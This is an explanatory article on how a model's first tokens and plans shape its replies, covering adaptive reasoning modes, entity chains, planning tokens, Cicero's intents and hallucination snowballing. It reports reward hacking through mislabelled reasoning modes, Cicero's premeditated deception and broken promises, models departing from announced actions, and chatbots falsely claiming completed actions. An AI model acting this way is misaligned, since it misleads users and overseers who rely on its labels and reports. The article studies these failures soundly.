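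Another way to keep both modes in use is to reward uncertainty directly. *AdaThinking-E* measures the entropy of the mode token, which is 1 bit when both modes are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. Early in training, the reward for the mode token is higher when entropy is high, so the model tries both modes. Later, the reward is higher when entropy is low, so the model settles on one mode for each question.

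Rewarding low entropy alone wouldn't prevent collapse, since a model that always picks [short] has an entropy of 0. The method therefore multiplies the entropy reward by a weight that depends on how accurate each mode was on the question. Comparing accuracies can mislead when one mode is rare. If 13 of 15 long replies are right and the only short reply is also right, the short mode looks better, at 100% against 87%. The method adds a correction for such cases that favours the mode the model already prefers if both are accurate.

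Developers still decide which mode to favour when both perform about equally well, although Wang, Guan and colleagues present the approach as free of human judgements about when to reason. Another of their corrections favours long reasoning when both modes do badly and direct answers when both do moderately or very well.

### Training only the first token

All of these methods also train the model on the text after the mode token, which takes most of the computation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train only on the mode token in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*. After fine-tuning a model to use both modes, they sample eight replies in each mode for every question, count the correct ones and update the probability of the mode token. They estimate that this takes about 2% of the computation of AdaptThink, a 2025 method that trains on whole replies.

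The savings come with a loss of accuracy. These are the MATH-500 results for the model that Fang and colleagues also used. The figures for the two older methods come from their original papers.

| Method | Correct | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Always long | 83.2% | 100% |
| AdaptThink | 82.0% | 23% |
| Thinkless | 81.9% | 52% |
| First token only | 77.6% | 21% |

Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of AIME was 78.6% when it always used long reasoning, and fell to 63.8% after the fine-tuning stage. Reinforcement learning on the first token then cut the share of long replies from 57% to 45%, while accuracy fell slightly to 62.0%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came before reinforcement learning, when the model began to choose a mode without having learned how.

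The way Kim and colleagues compute advantages may also limit what the model learns. They compare each question's short replies with the short replies to other questions, and do the same for long replies. The advantages within each mode add up to zero, which guards against a general drift to one mode but also means that a mode gets no overall boost for being better on every question. They multiply the rewards for short replies by a constant slightly above 1 to favour them, but dividing by the standard deviation within each mode cancels the constant.

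After training, the probability of [short] only weakly predicted whether the model would answer the question correctly, and how well it did so varied by benchmark.

### When the label stays and the text changes

Reinforcement learning on whole replies changes both the probability of each mode, p(c | x), and the probability of the text that follows the mode token, p(y | x, c), which is all that gives the token meaning.

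A bonus for short answers rewards a mismatch between the mode label and the reasoning that follows it. Suppose a model writes [short] and then reasons at length anyway. Its accuracy is p_long and its average reward is 2 × p_long − 1, which is γ × p_long more than it would earn for the same reasoning after [long]. With γ at 0.2 and an accuracy of 80%, the false label adds 0.16 to the average reward.

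*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour in AutoThink, another 2025 method with such a bonus. After AutoThink's first stage of training, replies to AIME problems averaged 10,845 tokens when labelled as direct answers and 11,976 when labelled as reasoning. In one example, the model closed its reasoning block at once, reasoned at length outside it, closed the block a second time and gave the right answer. Earning a reward this way, without doing what the developer intended, is called reward hacking.

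Limiting the length of direct answers helps, but a single limit for all questions works poorly, because a plain solution to a hard problem can be longer than needless reasoning about an easy one. Gan and colleagues set a limit for each question. They average the length of the final solutions that follow the reasoning in the long replies to that question, and allow a direct answer up to twice that average. A longer direct answer gets a reward of −2, even if it is correct. With this rule, direct answers to AIME problems averaged 995 tokens.

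The short mode in Thinkless also kept producing short answers, probably because of the extensive distillation before reinforcement learning. These answers averaged about 400 tokens in Gan and colleagues' tests. But the model used the short mode for at most 5% of the questions on any of their five benchmarks, most of which were hard.

The meaning of a short mode can drift during training even without a reward for brevity. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO in the short mode only and rewarded only correct answers. The prompt set the mode with an empty reasoning block, so the model had no label to choose. On AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its replies grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the number of words such as "wait" and "hmm" rose from 1.3 to 13 per reply.

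Zhu and colleagues argue that much of the improvement is thinking leakage, meaning that the model had begun to use its long mode's reasoning under the short mode's label. Longer replies alone don't prove this, since the model might have learned a new method that also takes more space. To test this, they found a small set of directions in the original model's activations that separate the two modes. While the trained model wrote, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, which removed 75% of the gain. Replacing an equally large set of directions chosen for their high variance removed 22%. In the reverse experiment, copying the trained model's values into the original model gave it half of the gain.

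They also found a likely source in the training signal. Among replies to the same question, the correct ones resembled the long mode slightly more than the wrong ones did. GRPO reinforces whatever correct replies have in common, so it moves the model towards long reasoning even though the reward has no term for length.

*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with three models and three training methods, including supervised fine-tuning. Nine trained models had improved and moved towards the long mode. Reversing that movement along a single direction removed between 42% and 79% of the improvement. Two others had moved away from the long mode and become less accurate. Reversing their movement made them more accurate, which suggests that the intervention does not simply damage the models. Intervening along a random direction had almost no effect.

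In Qwen3-8B, GRPO moved the short mode's average activations by up to 66% of the original distance between the modes, but the long mode's by only about 10%.

Reinforcement learning can therefore change how a model behaves in a mode without changing the mode's label. The evidence is limited to competition mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and neither team attributes the whole improvement to this change. Some of the improvement may come from the model getting better at answering directly. But for someone who picks the short mode to save money, an answer 2.7 times as long is a loss of control, even if it is more often right. The long mode was still far more accurate, at 74% on the same AIME problems.

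The short and long modes partly overlap before any further training. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* compared the short mode of Qwen3-8B with an older Qwen model that has no long mode. On AIME, the short mode averaged 4,062 tokens per answer and the older model averaged 1,729, and only Qwen3-8B wrote words such as "wait". A judge model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the short-mode answers from three Qwen3 models. These percentages probably overstate the overlap, because ordinary solutions to mathematics problems also show their steps.

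Better fine-tuning can separate the modes further. Wang, Yang and colleagues used more data, a larger share of direct answers, different questions for each mode, and a first phase of training on long reasoning only. On MATH-500, this cut the average short-mode answer from 1,085 to 585 tokens while maintaining accuracy. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) instead separates the modes in the network's architecture.

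Training only the first token removes the pressure, because the reward isn't used to train the text that follows. But it also keeps the short mode from improving, and in Thinkless that improvement was part of the reason the model came to answer more questions directly.

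## Plans written before the text

A mode token specifies how a model will answer but leaves the content open. A plan also specifies some of the content, such as the people a summary will name or the moves a message will propose. An operator can correct individual items in a plan, but the text can also depart from it in more ways than from a mode token.

### Entity chains in summaries

Models that summarise news articles sometimes hallucinate, meaning they add details the article doesn't contain. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained models to list a summary's names, dates and numbers before writing it. They call this list an entity chain.

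1. Take an article and its reference summary, the one the model should learn to imitate.
2. Run a tagging program on the summary to find the names, and search for dates and numbers with fixed patterns.
3. Put these entities in front of the summary in the order they appear, with one marker before the list and another before the summary.
4. Fine-tune the model to write the list and then the summary, given the article.

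For a two-sentence summary about the film *Frozen*, the chain lists "Frozen" and "Disney" for the first sentence, then "Princess Anna", "Kristoff" and "Snow Queen Elsa" for the second. At inference, the model writes its own chain, then the summary.

Writing a plan first doesn't by itself make a summary more accurate. Narayan and colleagues tested factual consistency on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In about 69% of its training examples, the reference summary contains an entity that isn't in the article, and a model trained on these examples learns to plan such entities too.

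However, a program can stop the model after it writes the chain and delete every entity, or part of an entity, that isn't in the article. The model then writes the summary from the remaining chain. In one example, the reference summary was about the football club Walsall signing Luke Leahy from Falkirk on a two-year contract.

| | Chain | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own chain | Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two | Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. |
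| After deletion | Walsall, Falkirk, Leahy | Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer. |

The deletion removed the incorrect first name. It also removed "two", which matched the reference summary but didn't appear in the article. The model then ended the sentence with "a free transfer", which the chain can't rule out because it isn't a name, date or number. Given the same three entities, a model with different training data wrote "for an undisclosed fee", so at least one of the two details must be wrong.

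That other model had trained only on examples where every entity in the reference summary appears in the article. The next table shows how deletion affected both models. The "easier" articles meet the same condition. Human raters scored factual consistency from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Test articles | Summary entities found in article: own chain | After deletion | Human rating: own chain | After deletion |
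|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Easier | 75% | 94% | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| All | Harder | 36% | 75% | 3.31 | 3.53 |
| Filtered | Easier | 81% | 94% | 4.19 | 4.41 |
| Filtered | Harder | 49% | 83% | 3.55 | 3.85 |

The automatic score rose sharply because the program deletes exactly what the score penalises. The human ratings moved much less. One of the four fell slightly, although Narayan and colleagues describe them all as improving, and none of the changes was statistically significant with 50 articles in each group. On the harder articles, combining filtered data with deletion scored 3.85, significantly better than the 3.15 for an ordinary summariser trained on all the data.

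Without deletion, planning did not improve the automatic score. The ordinary summariser, which wrote no chain, took 80% of its entities from the article on the easier set, compared with 75% for the planning model. So the chain was useful mainly because a program could correct it.

Many people now get summaries from general-purpose chatbots, which take instructions in ordinary language and don't need a fixed chain format. A user can ask for the names, dates and numbers first, compare them with the source, and then ask for a summary that uses only the correct ones. But a chatbot may never have been trained on pairs of chains and summaries, so the user can't assume that it will keep to the list.

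### Testing whether the text follows the plan

A text can match its plan without depending on it. A tester can check for dependence by editing only the plan.

1. Have the model write a plan and a text.
2. Change one item in the plan and keep the prompt the same.
3. Have the model write the text again from the edited plan.
4. Check whether the text changes in the way the edit calls for, and whether the rest stays as it was.
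5. Repeat this for many plans, and compare the results with texts written from the unedited plans.

Some content would appear in the text even if it were not in the plan, so the test has to compare texts written with and without it in the plan. If a name appears in 95% of texts when it is in the plan and in 60% after the tester deletes it from the plan, the plan accounts for only 35 percentage points. Some edits should also be ones the model would be unlikely to choose, since a plan close to what it would write anyway reveals little about the plan's effect.

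Entity chains do well on this test. When Narayan and colleagues replaced the model's chains on XSum with those from the reference summaries, the overlap between the summary's entities and the reference's rose from 55 to 99 out of 100. Small edits to the chain also carried over to the summary. For an article about Lord Browne, a former head of BP, swapping "Browne" and "BP" in the chain swapped them in the sentence, and adding "BBC" produced a summary that began "In an interview with the BBC".

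The model also followed a bad plan. When the chain was edited to "Brent Crude" and "Unions", the model falsely attributed the warning about oil prices to "the former chief executive of the Unions". A model that follows its plans this closely will also carry errors from its own plans into the text.

Deletion was less reliable than replacement. On the harder articles, a quarter of the entities in the full-data model's summaries still did not appear in the article, even though the program had removed all such entities from the chain. The model must have added most of them without listing them in the chain. In training, the chain had always listed every entity in the summary, so the model had never seen a chain that left some out.

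### Planning tokens and functional tokens

A plan can also consist of codes instead of words. Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, put new tokens before each step of a chain of thought to indicate what type of step comes next. They split worked solutions at line breaks and tried three ways of assigning types:

- **Arithmetic:** use the operation in the step, such as addition or multiplication.
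- **Clusters:** run the solution through a language model, average its activations over each step, and group steps with similar averages.
- **Learned clusters:** train a small network to compress these averages and group the steps at the same time.

They then fine-tuned a model on the solutions with the tokens in place, so that it learned to predict the type of each step before writing it. The new tokens add less than 0.001% to the model's parameters. In the main experiments, the model wrote six of these tokens before every step, which makes generation slower.

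These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The first three tests contain mathematics problems, and StrategyQA contains questions that require several facts to answer.

| Tokens before each step | GSM8K | MATH | AQUA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 7.2 | 41.3 | 69.5 |
| The same tokens every time | 47.9 | 7.9 | 42.5 | 70.3 |
| Arithmetic | 41.9 | 4.6 | 35.8 | not applicable |
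| Clusters | 49.6 | 8.4 | 44.1 | 71.5 |
| Learned clusters | 50.6 | 8.5 | 43.9 | 72.4 |

Across three models and the three mathematics tests, tokens chosen by learned clusters raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points, while putting identical tokens before every step raised it by about 2.1 points. Identical tokens contain no information about the step, so their benefit probably comes from the extra computation the network does while processing them. Only about 1.2 points of the gain depend on the tokens acting as a plan.

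Only the arithmetic tokens have an obvious meaning, and this model did worse with them than with no tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the less interpretable types worked better. A simple classifier could learn to predict a step's cluster from its text, so the clusters follow some pattern, but a person would have to read many steps to guess what it is.

In *CIRF*, Lee, Shen and colleagues (2026) replace the written steps with codes, which they call functional tokens. They generate ordinary chains of thought, split them at the numbered steps, and convert each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Steps from the same question tend to have similar lists because they share a topic, so the researchers subtract the question's average list from each one. A clustering method then assigns each step one of a fixed set of codes. The model learns to write these codes, sometimes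 with a short result after each, and then the answer.

On GSM8K, this shortens the reasoning from an average of 195 tokens to about four functional tokens, plus any results. For a problem that needs a multiplication and then an addition, the model might write "code 23, 32, code 16, 40" before the answer.

People can interpret at least some of these codes. Lee and colleagues looked at the training steps behind five common ones and found that code 23 stood for multiplication or division, 16 for addition, 3 for subtraction, 25 for choosing an answer and 18 for common sense. But a code gives only the kind of step. Code 18 covers both where attics are and how bright beaches are, so a reader can't tell from the code which fact the model relied on.

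The short results partly make up for this, because a reader can check whether 32 is a plausible product. They also make the model more accurate. Qwen3-8B answered 71.2% of GSM8K questions correctly with all the results. Its accuracy fell by 6.5 points when Lee and colleagues left out the less useful results, and by 16.5 points when they left out more.

The codes are also hard to verify. Their meanings come from the training text, and when the trained model writes code 23, there is no written step to confirm that it multiplied anything. A planning token is followed by a written step, so a reader can compare the two. To check a functional token, a tester could replace code 23 with code 16 and see whether the next result changes from a product to a sum. Lee and colleagues warn that their method may make individual reasoning steps harder to interpret.

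### Cicero's intended moves

In the systems above, the same model writes the plan and the text. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, had a separate planner. The game's seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and the rules allow them to break their agreements.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, conditioned Cicero's messages on "intents", which are sets of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. An intent works like a control code, but it specifies moves instead of a topic or style. The training data held nearly 13 million messages from human games but no record of what the players intended, so the team had to infer the intents.

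1. Train a model to predict players' moves from their conversations, using only turns in which the players seemed to be telling the truth.
2. For each message in the data, cut off the conversation at that point, add an invented agreement between the two players, and have this model predict their moves. These moves become the message's intent.
3. Train a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters to write each message given its intent, the earlier messages and the state of the board.

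Restricting the training data to truthful turns keeps the labelled intent consistent with the message. If a player promised to defend Belgium and then attacked it, labelling the promise with the attack as its intent would teach the dialogue model to write false promises.

During a game, a planning program predicts what the other players will do and picks Cicero's move. It also picks a move for the player Cicero is messaging, one that the player might plausibly make and that would help Cicero. The dialogue model writes candidate messages based on these moves, called intents, and filters discard the bad messages. The program recomputes the intents every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero plays the move most recently picked for it.

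The team published a small plan-editing test in which they gave Cicero, playing England, three different intents in the same position. Cicero asked France for support when its intent was to take Belgium, and offered support when its intent was to help France take Belgium.

Experts also judged unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They found that 93% of Cicero's messages were consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a similar model that received the board and the conversation but no intent. One of Cicero's filters, which looked for messages that contradicted their intent, caught 65% of them in a separate test.

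### When a plan becomes a promise

Cicero's developers wanted it to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They pursued this mainly by conditioning each message on the move Cicero currently intended to play. A filter limited its openness by removing messages that would lower its expected score, such as one telling a player that Cicero planned to attack them.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read transcripts of Cicero's games and found repeated deception. They point out that to commit honestly, a speaker must mean the commitment when making it and then keep it. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another case, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there.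 Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the plan to betray England came before the promise.

The broken agreement with England follows naturally from the design. An intent governs one message and has done its work once the dialogue model has written it. A promise has to affect a move that Cicero picks later, after the program has recomputed its plan. Cicero picks the move with the highest value of

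expected value + 0.003 × ln p(move | conversation)

Here p is the probability that a human player would make the move after that conversation. A promise raises p for the promised move, and this is the only term that directly favours keeping the promise. Suppose that after making a promise, a human would keep it with probability 0.90 and make one particular treacherous move with probability 0.01. The term then favours the promised move over the treacherous one by 0.003 × ln(0.90/0.01), or about 0.0135. If the expected value is a share of the game's points, Cicero would break its promise when the treacherous move raised its expected share by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

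The promise to defend England is harder to explain. It might have contradicted Cicero's intent, and the filter might have missed it. It was also about what Cicero would do if someone invaded, which the intent for the current turn may not have covered. The transcripts don't show which explanation is right, because they contain the messages and moves but not the intents.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counted broken commitments in 24 new games between Cicero and people. A program extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the moves each player made. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. Yet the human players, who knew that a bot was playing, suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and only 7.1% of other people's. Their suspicions were unreliable,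 because they correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages from other humans.

Cicero's rate per message is lower partly because it wrote more. It sent about 205 messages per game for each country it played, while humans sent about 107. Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per player per game, and humans broke about 1.4. These counts are rough, since only about half of the cases the program flagged were real. The program also compares individual moves, so it misses broken alliances, which are central to Park and colleagues' account. Wongkamjan and colleagues' figures therefore don't refute that account, but they do suggest that Cicero broke its word about specific moves no more often than its human opponents did.

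More recent models also act differently from what they announce. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models announce an action publicly and then choose one privately in six simple games. The models departed from their announcements in about 57% of scenarios, and most showed no awareness in their text that they were breaking a promise. Such an announcement poorly predicts what the model will do, even when the accompanying message fits the announcement well.

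One way to stop an agent from agreeing to a plan and then ignoring it is to enforce the plan externally. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes Diplomacy agents that negotiate joint plans as binding contracts.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises that chatbots can't keep, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that can't act until the user writes again. They don't count "let me check that" as a commitment if the chatbot checks in the same turn, because that is only a plan for the current reply. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four open-weight models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have done something in 45.9% of replies. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, though that model also judged the replies.

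Even with a scheduler, all five models sometimes promised a reminder and never scheduled it. Tang and colleagues detect this by checking whether the model called a suitable tool in the same turn as the promise. Telling the open-weight models what they could and couldn't do nearly halved their failures when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Rewriting the replies that failed their checks removed more failures than instructing the model to use the tool or decline, and led to fewer needless refusals.

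## How a wrong first choice shapes what follows

A wrong first choice can spoil the rest of the reply, because the model writes it with that choice in its context. The model may have had to choose before doing enough computation to get the answer right. It may also treat its choice as evidence about something it can't see, and write the rest of the reply as if that evidence were real.

### What one pass can compute

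A language model produces each token with a forward pass, which sends the text so far through a fixed number of layers. The calculations within a layer run in parallel, so only the layers run in sequence, and a harder question doesn't get more of them.

Suppose a user lists some one-way flights and asks whether they connect city B to city E. Following a route takes one step per flight, and each step depends on where the last one ended. A model that opens with "Yes" or "No" has to finish the search before it writes its first token. If it writes out the route instead, it gets another forward pass for every token, and each pass can use what the earlier ones produced.

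*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical result that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer can't solve such problems in a single step once they are large enough. The result doesn't show whether a dozen flights are too many for a particular model. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure this limit for a given system, as the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token.

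### The snowballing experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- **Primes:** is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The right answer was always yes.
- **Senators:** has any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college? The right answer was always no.
- **Flights:** do 12 one-way flights among 14 cities connect two given cities? The right answer was always no.

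They fixed the answers this way so that a model would have to support any wrong answer with a specific, easily checked false claim, such as a factorisation.

The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.7% of GPT-4's replies and 98.4% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.9%. When either model answered wrongly, it always went on to justify the answer. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 replied that it is not, because 13 × 745 = 9,677. The correct product is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

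Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing: an early mistake leads a model to make further false claims that it can recognise as false in isolation. These are GPT-4's results:

| Questions | Wrong answers, out of 500 | Supporting claim rejected when asked separately |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | 435 | 323 (74%) |
| Flights | 442 | 417 (94%) |

On average, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%. ChatGPT's rate varied from 37% on primes to 97% on flights.

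A wrong first answer makes further false claims hard to avoid. For example, 9,677 is prime, so if a model starts by writing that it is not, any factors it then gives will be wrong. The model can avoid a second false claim only by retracting its answer or giving no reasons for it.

But limited computation can't fully explain the low scores. Random guessing would get half of the questions right, and GPT-4 got a sixth. It must have leaned towards "No" on primes and "Yes" on the other two sets. Because every question in a set has the same right answer, the experiment can't distinguish this lean from an inability to work out the answer.

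The rejection rate for primes has a similar weakness. The right answer to "Is 9,677 divisible by 13?" is no, as it is for every false factor, so a model that always answered no would appear to detect all its earlier errors. The senator questions provide better evidence. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately, it confirmed that Hale represented New Hampshire but gave his college as Bowdoin.

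Raising the temperature hardly changed the results. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced GPT-4's error rate from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%. But a mistake within the reasoning can also lead to further mistakes. In one reply, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, and then relied on the one that didn't exist. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, it had made a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

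### What has changed since 2023

Recent models can do much more before their first token. *GraphDecisionBench* (Yang, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested models on whether two points in a network of 8 to 12 points were connected, with equal numbers of yes and no answers. GPT-5.4 got 96.2% right with its reasoning switched off, and GPT-6 Astra got 100% with reasoning. Several models with 4 billion parameters or fewer scored 50%, no better than guessing. Unlike in the flight questions, these connections run both ways. The difficulty also hasn't gone away, as GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 75% when the question was whether removing a point would split part of the network.

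In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to add the numbers for some of the words. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. Sinha and colleagues point out that a network could in theory do this sum in parallel, so the failures without reasoning aren't due only to too few layers.

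A model can also give a wrong answer when it could have given the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) tested nine models and found that in 16% to 47% of their hallucinated answers, the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 when the model began to answer. In about 80% of those cases, the most probable first token was consistent with the right answer, and the error came later.

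Sinha and colleagues also tested whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. They had models keep a running total over many turns, and edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this included even the largest models without reasoning. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because reinforcement learning had trained them to complete the task rather than to produce the most likely continuation of the text.

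Snowballing also occurs in ordinary factual writing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the claims in long answers from models running without a reasoning mode. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model.

The largest model tested still did better than the smallest, whether the previous claim was supported or not. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the largest. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. Some of the effect may come from hard topics, which would produce several errors in a row even if no error caused another. Chakrabarti reduces this problem by comparing claims only within answers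 that contain both supported and unsupported ones.

Reasoning helps less when the wrong text is a whole solution rather than a single number. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put an incorrect draft in the prompt and told 11 reasoning models to check it before solving the problem themselves. On ten hard problems from AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 17.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.8%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on those problems and by about six on a similar set from 2025.

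Telling the open-weight models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy on most tests. On a number puzzle, their new solutions still had much the same structure as the draft. A few of the open-weight models wrote the drafts, so most models were given another model's mistakes. The experiment therefore shows the effect of wrong text in general rather than the effect of a model's own commitment.

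### The prize and the frog

More computation helps with primes because the question contains everything needed to find the answer, but more computation can't supply missing information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model that lacks information can go wrong by learning from someone who had it.

One of two boxes contains a prize, and the other contains a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where it is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the recordings leave out where the prize was before the expert chose.

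The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model plays the game by doing what it predicts the expert would do, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize there, although the correct probability is 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world. We can infer that the prize is in box 1 if the expert opens it, but not if the model picks it at random, because the prize's location didn't influence that pick.

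The two cases call for different calculations. Conditioning updates on the action as something observed. Intervening treats the action as something imposed from outside, which Judea Pearl's notation writes as do(action). In both, we average over the two possible locations of the prize:

conditioning: p(prize | box 1) = p(in 1 | box 1) × 1 + p(in 2 | box 1) × 0 = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

intervening: p(prize | do(box 1)) = p(in 1) × 1 + p(in 2) × 0 = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

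Only the weights on the two locations differ. What the model finds in the box is still good evidence in either case.

A delusion can even survive bad results. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model, which doesn't know which machine is best, tries machine 3 and loses. Before the loss, the chance that machine 3 was the best was 20%. Afterwards it is

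conditioning: (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

intervening: 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 8%

With conditioning, the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it, because the evidence that "an expert" chose it outweighs the loss. In one of three simulated runs with conditioning, the model played the same wrong machine for the last 18 of 20 rounds and won only four times. With intervening, all three runs ended on the best machine.

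### Tokens copied from people who knew more

A decision token can cause the same error if the training data's labellers knew something the model can't see. In the earlier question about who designed a town's old post office, the labellers might have had access to a town archive that covers half of the buildings, with nothing in the questions to indicate which ones. They would have written [answer], the name, and "according to the town archive" when the archive named the architect, and [decline] when it didn't.

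A model trained on these examples produces [answer] half the time. In training, the labeller's [answer] was evidence that the archive had an entry, and a reply that began with it always cited the archive. The model will therefore cite the archive with a probability near 1 after its own [answer], even though that [answer] isn't evidence of an entry. The archive has no entry for half of the questions the model answers.

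An operator who forces [answer] causes the same problem. Reasoning at length before the token won't help unless the model can look in the archive. (A request for a lucky return also misleads a model, but there the false evidence is a number that the operator supplied.)

Opening the wrong box has a definite result, the frog. But the training data doesn't show how a reply should continue when [answer] is the wrong choice, because no labeller ever wrote [answer] and then found that the archive had no entry.

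Ortega and colleagues support their argument with mathematics and small simulations, not with tests of language models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models become more confident after seeing an answer in their context, even an incorrect one. This result fits the argument, but a model that simply tends to copy would do the same.

### When the error disappears

The problem vanishes if there is no hidden cause. If the archive entry is in the prompt, the token adds no information about it, so conditioning and intervening give the same result. If the prompt contains only strong hints about the entry, the error will be small. Training labels can also depend on what the model knows rather than on what a person knows. Cohen and colleagues trained their [IDK] token this way, using labels that came from the model's own wrong predictions.

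The alternative is to train the model on the consequences of its own choices. Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure that they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The model predicts which action the expert would take, and then takes an action of its own.
2. The expert, who can see the hidden information, reveals what they would have done. The loss depends on how probable the model thought that action was.
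3. Training continues from the model's action, including whatever results from it.

In the box game, the model's picks would lead to the frog half the time, so it would learn that its choice predicts nothing about the prize.

Recordings of the expert can't replace the live expert. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a situation with different hidden facts. Collecting more recordings doesn't solve this, because the hidden facts influenced all of them.

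Reinforcement learning on whole replies also trains a model on text that follows its own first token. If the scorer can check the archive, replies that cite a missing entry will get low scores and become less probable. A scorer without access to the archive may reward a confident citation of a missing entry.

### Training a model to retract

If a wrong start is sometimes unavoidable, a model needs to be able to recover from one. Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on examples that contain a wrong solution, a statement that it was wrong, and then the right solution.

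Models without that training rarely admit such mistakes. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton, and kept those that the model contradicted when answering separate questions. They then started the model's reply with the wrong answer and let the model continue. The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and which of two sets the questions came from.

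Sometimes the model stopped too soon to retract a wrong answer. On the questions about politicians and other professions, Llama-3.1-8B ended the sentence or the reply immediately after the name 74% of the time. Adding the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue, raised its retraction rate from 26% to 57%. On questions about the children of celebrities, this made no real difference.

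Yang and Jia also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 3,500 examples that followed the name with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". The results are for new questions of the same two kinds. About half of the test answers were wrong, so the last column can be calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Model | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
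| Professions and birthplaces | Original | 26% | 3% |
| Professions and birthplaces | Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% |
| Children of celebrities | Original | 15% | 4% |
| Children of celebrities | Fine-tuned | 90% | 10% |

The fine-tuned model retracts most wrong answers but also many right ones. These mistaken retractions would matter more in ordinary use, where we hope fewer than half of the answers are wrong. If only a fifth were wrong and the retraction rates for professions stayed the same, the model would retract 17% of all answers correctly and 19% mistakenly, so more than half of its retractions would be mistakes.

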